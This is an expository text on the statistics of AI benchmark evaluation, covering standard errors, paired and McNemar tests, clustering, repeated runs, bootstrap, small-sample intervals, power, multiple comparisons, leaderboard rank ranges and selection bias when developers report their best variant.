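A developer might object to putting any error bar on a benchmark that it has run in full. The model attempted all 500 items, so nobody drew a sample, and the score should be as free of sampling error as the census of wholesale and retail employers.

Survey statistics supports the objection on its own terms. When an evaluator draws n items at random from a finite list of N, the standard error includes a finite-population correction:

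$$SE = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on a random 250 of the 500 items, this gives a standard error of 1.8 points. With all 500 items, the first bracket is zero, so the standard error is zero too.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat evaluation this way. One of their populations is a set of 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, with a grade recorded for one model's answer to each question, so they know the model's exact accuracy on each of 34 task types. They repeatedly drew random samples of a tenth of the questions and found that their 95% intervals contained the known values 93% to 95% of the time. They needed no assumptions about questions outside the set.

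The census objection holds when the items matter in themselves. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions have all been published, and important open problems such as P versus NP in computer science. A model's proof of a famous conjecture would be impressive regardless of how the model did on similar conjectures. Kawano and colleagues add the example of customer-support conversations that a system handled over a certain period, where a manager may only want to know how many went well.

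Even here, the objection applies only to the items. Unless the model always gives the same answers, a full run is still a sample of its possible answers, so prediction noise remains. The developer can avoid that too, but only by limiting the claim to the result of one run: "Larch 2 solved 405 of these 500 problems on this run."

The objection fails for claims about skill. One test is whether the claim would still be about the same thing if every item were replaced with another of the same kind and quality. If so, its author was using the items as a sample. "Larch 2 is better at programming than Larch 1" passes this test, because no customer has a particular interest in those 500 problems. "Larch 2 has proved this conjecture" fails it, because the claim is about one specific conjecture. A developer who makes the census argument should therefore make claims only about the listed problems, not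 about "programming".

The usual statistical standards also apply to very small benchmarks of hard tasks once models solve a fair number of the tasks, as they do on most benchmarks in use. Defenders of such benchmarks argue that a model can't solve the tasks by guessing, and Wang accepts that one solved open problem is impressive without a larger sample. But tasks that models often solve are no longer so special, and on a test made up entirely of open problems, evaluators should expect a score of zero, from which they would learn little.

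### What the hypothetical population can justify

To make a claim about skill, the evaluator needs a population of items larger than the benchmark. Miller supplies one by assuming that the benchmark's items were drawn at random from an infinite population. Skill can then be defined as the model's mean score over that population, and the usual formulas give an interval for it from one set of results.

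Most benchmarks are convenience collections, not random samples. Their makers used the items they could get, such as questions from old examinations, bug reports from public software projects or problems written by willing experts, and then discarded items that seemed too easy, ambiguous or hard to grade. It is hard to say what population such a collection represents. Hardy and colleagues treat the tasks as draws from each benchmark's own process of construction and grading. The interval then describes only how far the score might have moved if the same makers had repeated that process.

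That is worth knowing, but it is much narrower than a claim about programming in general. Hardy and colleagues say that generalizing to new tasks of the same kind does not establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. "Similar items" can also be defined in different ways. NIST's study, using a GLMM, found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The models would probably score higher on a population of questions with half as much chemistry, and the standard error formula gives no reason to prefer either mixture. Nor can any interval show whether the items cover the skill in the benchmark's name.

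One part of the assumption, that the items are independent, can be checked and corrected for. The simple formula requires it, and Anthropic notes that many evaluations violate it. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 questions in ten languages each. A model that misunderstands a question in French may well misunderstand it in German. Miller treats each group of related items, called a cluster, as the unit that the makers drew, and adds the correlations within clusters to the variance. In results from Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

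The hypothetical population is most useful for rejecting claims. If a lead could easily be luck even with ideally drawn items, the developer has not shown that its model is better, and uncertainty about where the items came from usually adds to the doubt. (Benchmarks with a fixed number of items per subject are a partial exception, because their scores vary less than they would with a purely random draw.) But a narrow interval that excludes zero supports a claim about similar items only to the extent that the collection resembles a random draw, and the scores alone cannot show how closely it does.

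### Drawing the items at random

Kawano and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The evaluator can then weight each result by one divided by that chance, so an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten items. Over repeated samples, the weighted averages center on the true value, however the results are distributed.

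An experiment with PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 language model responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, shows what can go wrong when nonrandom samples are analysed as if they were random. Responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. As with the faulty answer key, the bias remained as the samples grew, and far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true value.

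In samples of 5% of the responses, the distortion came from a correlation of only 0.029, in absolute value, between a response's rating and whether it was selected. The bias in an unweighted average, measured in standard deviations of the ratings, equals that correlation times √((1 − f)/f), where f is the fraction sampled. The bias here is about 0.13 standard deviations, more than seven times the standard error for a random sample of the same size, about 3,400 responses.

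Benchmark makers create a similar relationship when they discard items that existing models solve. If they kept only problems that Larch 1 had failed, Larch 1 would do badly on the benchmark and almost any other model would look better.

Random selection is easy when the benchmark already exists and an evaluator wants to save money by running part of it. Some evaluators instead choose items that predicted the full score well for earlier models. Kawano and colleagues cite research in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones. But if the benchmark is a convenience collection, a random subset gives an unbiased estimate only of benchmark accuracy and doesn't support conclusions about generalized accuracy.

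To improve that step, the makers would have to sample the benchmark's problems from a list, but no list of all programming problems exists. A developer could, however, list every bug report that users of its coding tool submitted in September and draw 500 at random. An interval computed from those 500 would apply to all of September's reports, without assuming a hypothetical population. Extending the claim to October, or to users of another company's tool, would again require arguing that those reports are similar.

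## Testing whether one model scores higher than another

Suppose a developer runs two coding models, A and B, once each on 500 bug reports drawn at random from September's list. A fixes 400 and B fixes 384, so A leads by 3.2 percentage points. The developer wants to claim that A is better at fixing bugs of this kind. Whether the results support that claim depends on the test and the significance level, and defensible choices give different answers.

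The item-by-item results are as follows:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 352 | 48 | 400 |
| A wrong | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Total | 384 | 116 | 500 |

Published scores usually give only the totals. To fill in the four inner cells, an evaluator needs a record of which items each model got right.

### The unpaired test

When two scores come from independent sets of items, their variances add:

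$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.768 \times 0.232}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

The lead of 3.2 points is 1.23 times the standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.9 to 8.3 points. This test gives the developer little support for the claim.

The unpaired test needs only each model's score and the number of items it was tested on. Miller points out that an outsider can use it even if two developers ran different random subsets of a benchmark. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, offers unpaired tests for cases where only total scores are public (*evalci*, 2026).

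The formula fails when both models answered the same items, because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the 500 reports happened to include unusually many hard ones, both scores fell. Much of this shared error cancels out of the difference between the scores, but the formula includes it twice, once for each score.

Checking whether two error bars overlap is an even stricter test. The 95% intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 73.1% to 80.5% for B, overlap. With scores like these, the bars would separate only at a lead of about 7 points, although a lead of about 5 points is significant at the 5% level in an unpaired test.

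### The paired test

A paired comparison gives each item a difference: +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if the models did equally well. The average of the 500 differences is again 3.2 points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. For right-or-wrong items, with b items that only A solved and c that only B solved, this becomes:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.160 - 0.001}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

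The standard error falls from 2.6 to 1.8 points, and the p-value falls to about 0.07. The 90% interval is 0.3 to 6.1 points, and the 95% interval is −0.3 to 6.7. The developer could now report the lead without a label at the Census Bureau's significance level of 0.10, but not at 0.05. With the unpaired test, it would have needed a label at either level.

The gain comes from the correlation between the two models' results, as Miller's version of the formula shows:

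$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B)}$$

Here the correlation is 0.53, because B failed on most of the reports that A failed on. Miller recommends that developers publish these correlations along with the paired differences. An outsider could then do the paired test without the item-level results. If two models had opposite strengths, the correlation would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but it would still be the right one to use.

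Where no correlation is available, Wang's rule of thumb gives an approximate variance for the paired difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the score of one of the models. The standard error of the difference is then about the same as that of a single score. For A and B, the rule gives a variance of 0.160, compared with the actual 0.159. The rule works less well for models that are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test, because their errors are nearly independent. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for refusal rates or other safety scores.

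*DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether agents can look up facts and calculate with them, illustrates the effect of pairing. On 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. An unpaired test on those percentages would give a p-value of about 0.62. The published paired test, which counted an answer as right if it won a majority vote over three runs, gave 0.243, which is still not significant. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant at the 0.1% level.

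Pairing removes only differences between items, so it does not correct for a difference between the two models' harnesses.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong items, McNemar's test is simpler. It uses only the reports on which A and B had different results, of which there were 80. If neither model were better, each of these "discordant" items would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 80 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 48 to 32.

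*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test, in which b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. For A and B, the two-sided p-value is 0.093. A common approximation, used for instance in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), compares the following statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom:

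$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{15^2}{80} \approx 2.8$$

This gives a p-value of 0.094. Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which accounts for counts changing in whole steps. Without it, the p-value is 0.074, almost the same as in the paired test above.

The exact test is slightly too conservative, for the same reason that the correction exists. With 80 discordant items, a result is significant at the 5% level only if the split is 50 to 30 or wider. Chance alone produces such a split 3.3% of the time, so the actual false positive rate is 3.3% rather than 5%. The exact test is still preferable when there are few discordant items, because the approximations then become unreliable. *evalci* uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant items and the corrected approximation for 25 or more.

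In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method solves 15 of 20 problems and another solves 8. Their results differ on only nine problems, eight solved by the first method and one by the second. The exact p-value is 0.039, but the normal approximation behind the paired standard error would put it below 0.01.

The analyst must also choose between a two-sided test, which counts uneven splits in either direction, and a one-sided test, which counts only splits in favour of the new model or method. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which compares methods for passing information between models without text, used a one-sided test. For A and B, this would halve the p-value to 0.046, and the developer could claim significance at the 5% level. A one-sided test is valid if chosen in advance, but at 5% it requires no stronger evidence of improvement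 than a two-sided test at 10%. It also cannot show that a new model is significantly worse. Developers who choose the direction after seeing the scores double their rate of false positives.

Items on which the models agree do not affect the p-value of McNemar's test, but they do affect the size of the difference, although textbook explanations often say they carry no information about it. If A is right on 48 of 80 discordant items and B is right on the other 32, A leads by 3.2 points on a benchmark of 500 items but by only 0.3 points on one of 5,000, and the p-value is the same. A report of McNemar's test should therefore include a confidence interval for the difference. The test also cannot handle partial credit or scores averaged over several runs, but the paired standard error can.

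### Items that come in groups

All of these tests assume that the items are independent. Suppose instead that the developer had drawn 100 customers at random and taken five bug reports from each. Reports from one customer tend to involve the same software, so a model that does well on one may do well on the others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. The evaluator subtracts the average difference from each item's difference, adds up the results within each group, and squares each group's total:

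$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{group}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference. If the items in a group are unrelated, their deviations from d̄ mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they tend to deviate in the same direction, the group totals are large and so is the standard error.

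The size of the effect depends on how many items each group has and how strongly they are correlated. For groups of m items with correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the differences between A and B had a correlation of only 0.1 within each customer's five reports, the design effect would be 1.4. The standard error would rise from 1.8 to 2.1 points and the p-value from 0.07 to 0.13, so A's lead would no longer be significant at the 10% level.

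Miller measured the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column shows the correlation that each ratio implies if all groups are of equal size:

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
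| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage, but correcting for clustering triples the standard error on DROP and barely changes it on RACE-H. Evaluators cannot tell from a benchmark's format whether clustering matters, so they have to calculate its effect.

These ratios are for single scores. The standard error of a comparison depends on the correlation between the two models' score differences on related questions. This correlation may be smaller, because a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and the shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining correlation can still be large enough to change the result. In an invented example of Miller's, one model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM. The lead has a p-value of about 0.03 with ordinary unpaired standard errors,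 but about 0.11 with paired and clustered ones.

The clustered formula fails when there are few groups, because it must estimate the variation between groups from those groups alone. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, raised this to 85%.

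Qiu found worse results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from only 12 software repositories. He drew 40 tasks from a few repositories and resampled whole repositories. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ.

Qiu's remedy is to take the correlation from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. When repositories or templates were few, this brought coverage of nominal 95% intervals to between 93% and 98%. Data from three earlier systems were nearly as good as data from ten for planning a SWE-bench evaluation. The remedy did not work on GSM-Symbolic, where coverage was as low as 76%, when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

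Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. Qiu estimates the correlation at 0.034 for a typical system on SWE-bench Verified. With an average of 42 tasks per repository, the design effect would be about 2.4, which would make the standard error of a full-benchmark score about one and a half times the ordinary one. The repositories differ greatly in size, which would increase the standard error further. This correction applies to claims about programming in other repositories, but not to claims about these 12 alone.

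### Averaging over several runs

A and B each attempted the bug reports once, so part of the standard error of 1.8 points is prediction noise. If each model attempts every item K times and the evaluator averages the results for each item, the standard error of the difference becomes:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here ω² is the data variance of the difference, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances. The single-run results for A and B give only the sum of these three variances, 0.159. If prediction variance made up two thirds of that sum, ten runs of each model would lower the standard error from 1.8 to 1.1 points, and further runs could never lower it below 1.0.

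Because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, extra runs tend to help. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from data noise was usually less than half of the one from prediction noise. He illustrates the combined benefit of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, which has 164 items, for models that score about 50%:

| Test | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
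|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either step alone helps only moderately, because the remaining noise is still large. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant. A test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time, so it can reliably detect only larger differences.

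A common mistake is to treat repeated answers as new items. Ten runs on 500 bug reports give 5,000 answers per model, and an evaluator who treated them all as independent would get a standard error of about 0.6 points. If a third of the variance is data noise, the correct standard error is 1.1 points. The evaluator should average the answers to each item first and then calculate the standard error across the 500 averages.

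For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes prediction noise completely, so the evaluator doesn't need repeated runs. The method does not work when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

Averaging over many runs also makes very small differences significant. Wang imagines one model with a 60% chance of success on every question and another with 61%. With enough runs, the difference becomes significant however little it matters in practice. The average can also be the wrong measure. In another of his examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while a second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but a user who can check answers and try again will eventually solve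 every problem with the first model and only half with the second.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces formulas with repeated sampling from the results. The evaluator draws 500 times with replacement from the 500 bug reports, so some reports appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates A's lead over B on this new set and repeats the process, often 10,000 times. The standard deviation of these leads estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

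The bootstrap must keep both models' results on each item together when resampling, or it loses the benefit of pairing. Wang shows this with two versions of a model in training, tested on SWE-bench Verified. When he resampled the two sets of results separately, he could not tell the versions apart. Resampling them together gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each item's results over five consecutive stages of training raised this to 3.5.

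For a plain average, the bootstrap gives almost the same answer as the paired formula. Wang derives the bootstrap variance for right-or-wrong items and gets the same expression in b and c. Because the two agree, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. Like the formula, the bootstrap treats related items as independent unless the evaluator resamples whole groups, and it cannot show variation missing from the original sample.

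A permutation test works better when there are few items. *evalci* randomly flips the sign of each item's difference, as if the labels "A" and "B" were interchangeable, and counts how often this produces a lead as large as the observed one. With 12 items or fewer, it tries every pattern of signs (at most 4,096). For items scored as right or wrong, this is the same as McNemar's exact test.

### Small test sets and perfect scores

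Most of these methods rely on the central limit theorem to treat averages as approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not do this with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower with fewer questions, and the bootstrap did no better.

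The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, and the shortfall is largest for very high and very low scores. For a model whose true accuracy is 95%, the standard interval contains that figure only about 88% of the time with 100 questions and about 64% of the time with 20.

These failures have two causes. First, the formula p(1 − p)/n uses the observed score in place of the true one, so a lucky high score also makes the interval too narrow. Second, the normal distribution is symmetric, but a model that is right 95% of the time has much more room to score below its true accuracy than above it. With very few questions, the interval can extend above 100%.

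In the extreme case, a model answers all 20 questions correctly, so p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% will get a perfect score 36% of the time. The bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width, because every resample contains only correct answers. More items do not solve this problem, since 500 correct answers out of 500 also give a standard error of zero.

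For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With p for the observed score and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval is:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4np(1-p) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval contains the true accuracies that are compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each accuracy would imply. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian method assumes at the start that all accuracies are equally plausible and gives 84% to 99.9%. An older exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 83% to 100%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

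These alternatives give nearly the same results as the standard formula on larger benchmarks. For A's 400 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, and the standard interval is 76.5% to 83.5%. Developers could use the Wilson interval for every right-or-wrong score, without deciding when a benchmark is too small for the standard formula.

For paired comparisons on small sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard paired interval and the bootstrap both fell well short of their stated coverage. They recommend a Bayesian model of the four cells in the results table, which allows for correlation between the two models. It can also give the probability that A is better than B, which many readers mistake a p-value for. For the bug reports, that probability would be roughly 96%. This figure depends on a prior under which a lead of 30 points is about as plausible as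 a lead of 3. A prior that put more weight on small differences would lower it.

The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies came from the uniform distribution that these methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by generating accuracies from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals for a single score were then too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the standard intervals.

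How many items are enough for the normal approximation is a matter of judgement. Wang accepts it above about 100 items, while Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a fixed limit. When comparing two models, the number of discordant items (those on which the models' results differ) is a better guide than the size of the benchmark. If only six of 1,000 items are discordant, the effective sample size is six, and the evaluator should use an exact test.

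### How large a difference a test can detect

An evaluator can calculate before running anything whether a benchmark is large enough. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so it must be 2.8 standard errors in total. With a paired variance v, which is roughly the share of items on which the models differ, Miller's formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference of δ becomes:

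$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.16}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

If two models differ on 16% of items, as A and B do, detecting a true lead of 3 points takes about 1,400 items, or about 1,100 at a significance level of 10%. By Wang's rule of thumb, 16% is typical for models that score about 80% or 20%. For models that score about 50%, v is closer to 0.25, and detecting the same lead would take about 2,200 items.

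In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 items, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the example assumes no prediction noise. If each model answered every question once, and each answer was marked right or wrong, the same formula would give almost 3,900 items.

Many benchmarks in use in 2026 are much smaller than this. The table shows the smallest difference that a paired test of one run per model would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level, if the models differ on 16% of independent items:

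| Benchmark | Items | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 12 points |
| DRBENCHER | 268 | 6.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.0 points |
| ARC-C, as used in *Latent Cache Flow* | 1,150 | 3.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.0 point |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified is optimistic for claims about programming in general, because its tasks come from only 12 repositories. Some tests are too small for the calculation to make sense. Bowyer and colleagues list AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems. Two models that differ on 16% of them would differ on two or three problems. A two-sided exact test needs at least six discordant problems to give a significant result at the 5% level, so a single run of each model could not show a significant difference.

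*Latent Cache Flow* reports that one version of its new method beat the older method by 2.6 points on a benchmark of 5,632 questions (p < 0.001). Its leads of 2.1 points on ARC-C and 1.8 points on a benchmark of 500 questions were not significant, even with a one-sided test. These two benchmarks were too small to confirm a lead of about 2 points, so their results do not contradict the result on the larger one.

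Developers who cannot add items can run each item several times instead. If two thirds of the variance between A and B were prediction noise, running each item ten times would reduce the number of items needed to detect a 3-point lead from about 1,400 to about 560. That would take about 5,600 answers per model instead of 1,400, so adding new items is more efficient when they are cheap, but often they are not. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and lawyers checked, at an estimated cost of about $2 million.

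All these figures are for a single planned comparison, and testing many models or benchmarks at once requires even larger samples. Low power also distorts the leads that developers report. If A's true lead were 3 points, a paired test on 500 items would find it significant at the 5% level only about 39% of the time, when the observed lead was at least about 3.5 points. A developer who announced only significant results would therefore always overstate A's lead.

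## Rankings, records and many comparisons at once

The test of A against B was a single planned comparison. A launch table with six models and ten benchmarks allows 150 pairwise comparisons, fifteen on each benchmark, and the most attractive claims depend on many of them. A model "leads" or is "the best" on a benchmark only if its true average is higher than that of every other model in the table. "State of the art" extends the claim to every model that anyone has tested.

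Moore and colleagues give examples of how to write about ranks that the data cannot establish. In one, the author reports that Minnesota had the lowest estimated share of people without health insurance, but adds that its rate was not statistically different from those of Rhode Island, Wisconsin and Iowa. In another, the survey was too small to rank most of the countries where foreign-born residents came from, so the author says only that Asian and Latin American countries made up nine of the top ten, and refers readers to the confidence intervals. A developer could follow the Minnesota example by writing, "Larch 2 had the highest score, but it was not statistically different from Alder's."

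### False positives across many tests

Suppose that two models are equally good at everything and a developer compares them on 20 benchmarks with no items in common. At the 5% significance level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. The chance of at least one false positive is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

At the 10% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 88%. False positives are equally likely to favour either model, so at the 5% level the developer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant win to announce.

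Moore and colleagues warn that many pairwise tests can lead to wrong conclusions. Their sample wording tells readers that some comparisons needed an adjustment to keep the overall confidence level at 90%, but they do not prescribe a method. These are common choices:

- **Bonferroni** divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 20 tests and a 5% level, each p-value must be below 0.0025. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, however the tests are related.
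- **Holm** gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.
- **The false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among the results that the analyst declares significant. To keep it at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/m. The analyst finds the largest k that passes and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones.

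In the invented results below, Larch 2 scores 81.0% on a 500-item benchmark, and the developer compares it with five rivals. Each paired difference has a standard error of 1.8 points.

| Rival | Score | Larch 2's lead | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 75.0% | 6.0 points | 0.0009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Elm | 76.4% | 4.6 points | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
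| Cedar | 76.8% | 4.2 points | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Birch | 77.4% | 3.6 points | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Alder | 79.4% | 1.6 points | 0.37 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, Larch 2 is significantly ahead of four rivals. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

The developer cannot call Larch 2 the best under any of these methods, because its lead over Alder could easily be due to chance. A claim to first place on one benchmark needs no further correction, since it already requires a significant lead over every rival. If two models truly tied for first, a two-sided test at the 5% level would put one of them significantly ahead about 5% of the time. With more models tied, this would happen less often, because the runner-up would usually be closer to the leader. But the requirement is hard to meet. If Larch 2 truly led every rival by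 3 points, each test would be significant only 39% of the time, so all five would be significant at most 39% of the time.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

An evaluator can also give each model a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly behind it. With Holm's correction, Larch 2 is significantly ahead of two of its five rivals and none is significantly ahead of it, so its rank lies between first and fourth.

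Giving a range of ranks for all six models at once takes 15 pairwise comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0033, which corresponds to a gap of about 5.3 points. Only Larch 2 and Fir are that far apart. The evaluator could say that Larch 2 ranks from first to fifth, that Fir ranks from second to sixth, and that each of the other four could rank anywhere from first to sixth. The benchmark is too small to establish most of the ranking that the scores suggest.

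One well-known leaderboard publishes ranges of this kind. On Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model converts these votes into scores s. On the scale used in chess, where the points are called Elo points, the chance that users prefer model A to model B, leaving out ties, is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

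Arena derives each model's "rank spread" from the confidence intervals of the scores. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. For its worst rank, Arena counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. On 18 November 2026, the top of Arena's text leaderboard, in the version that excludes ties, looked like this:

| Rank by score | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
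|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,550 ± 13 | 3,309 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,547 ± 7 | 15,792 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,533 ± 8 | 9,426 | 1–7 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,526 ± 8 | 11,852 | 3–11 |

Three models could be first. Further down, a Moonshot model in 24th place with 2,974 votes could rank anywhere from 9th to 48th.

Arena checks whether two models' intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference between the models directly. The second- and third-place models are 14 points apart. If their intervals are 95% intervals with independent errors, that gap has a p-value of about 0.01, yet the models' rank spreads overlap. When two intervals have equal width, the overlap rule is equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006, roughly the Bonferroni threshold for nine comparisons. The rank spreads therefore make some allowance for the number of models, but that allowance is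 not calculated for a leaderboard with more than 300.

Readers can easily miss this uncertainty. On 22 November 2026, the default text leaderboard of Arena (2026) showed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, 7 points above the next model, and no intervals. A 7-point lead means that users would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to the next model about 51% of the time. The page listed 9.2 million votes across 427 models, but the precision of a lead depends mainly on the votes for the two models being compared. If the scores were about as uncertain as those of the top two models four days earlier, a lead would have to be about 15 points to be significant at the 5% level.

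### Choosing the best result

Developers usually train several variants of a model and release one. Suppose ten variants are equally good, their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, and the developer reports the highest score. The average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54, so the reported score will be too high by an average of 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.1 points for two to 4.5 for fifty.

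The usual confidence interval does not allow for choosing the best of several scores. A 95% interval around the best of ten scores contains the true average only about 78% of the time, and one around the best of 27 contains it only about half the time.

The excess is smaller if all variants answer the same items, because the luck they share does not affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.53 between the scores, as for models A and B, choosing the best of ten variants adds about 2.1 points instead of 3.1. The shared luck remains in the reported score, but the selection does not increase it.

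Choosing among variants can also find a better model. If the variants' true averages have a standard deviation of τ and each score has a standard error of σ, the average inflation for the winner is:

$$\text{inflation} = c_K\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Here c_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. With ten variants and σ and τ both equal to 2 points, the winner will on average score 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is luck. To find out how good the winner is, the developer can test it again on new items. The new score has the ordinary standard error and no selection bias if the developer reports it whatever it turns out to be.

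The same problem arises when a developer chooses among prompts or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Messing found that average accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts that asked for the same thing. A developer that reported the best of the four for its own model but tried only one for a rival could gain a point. Some of the difference between prompts may be real, but then the developer is comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

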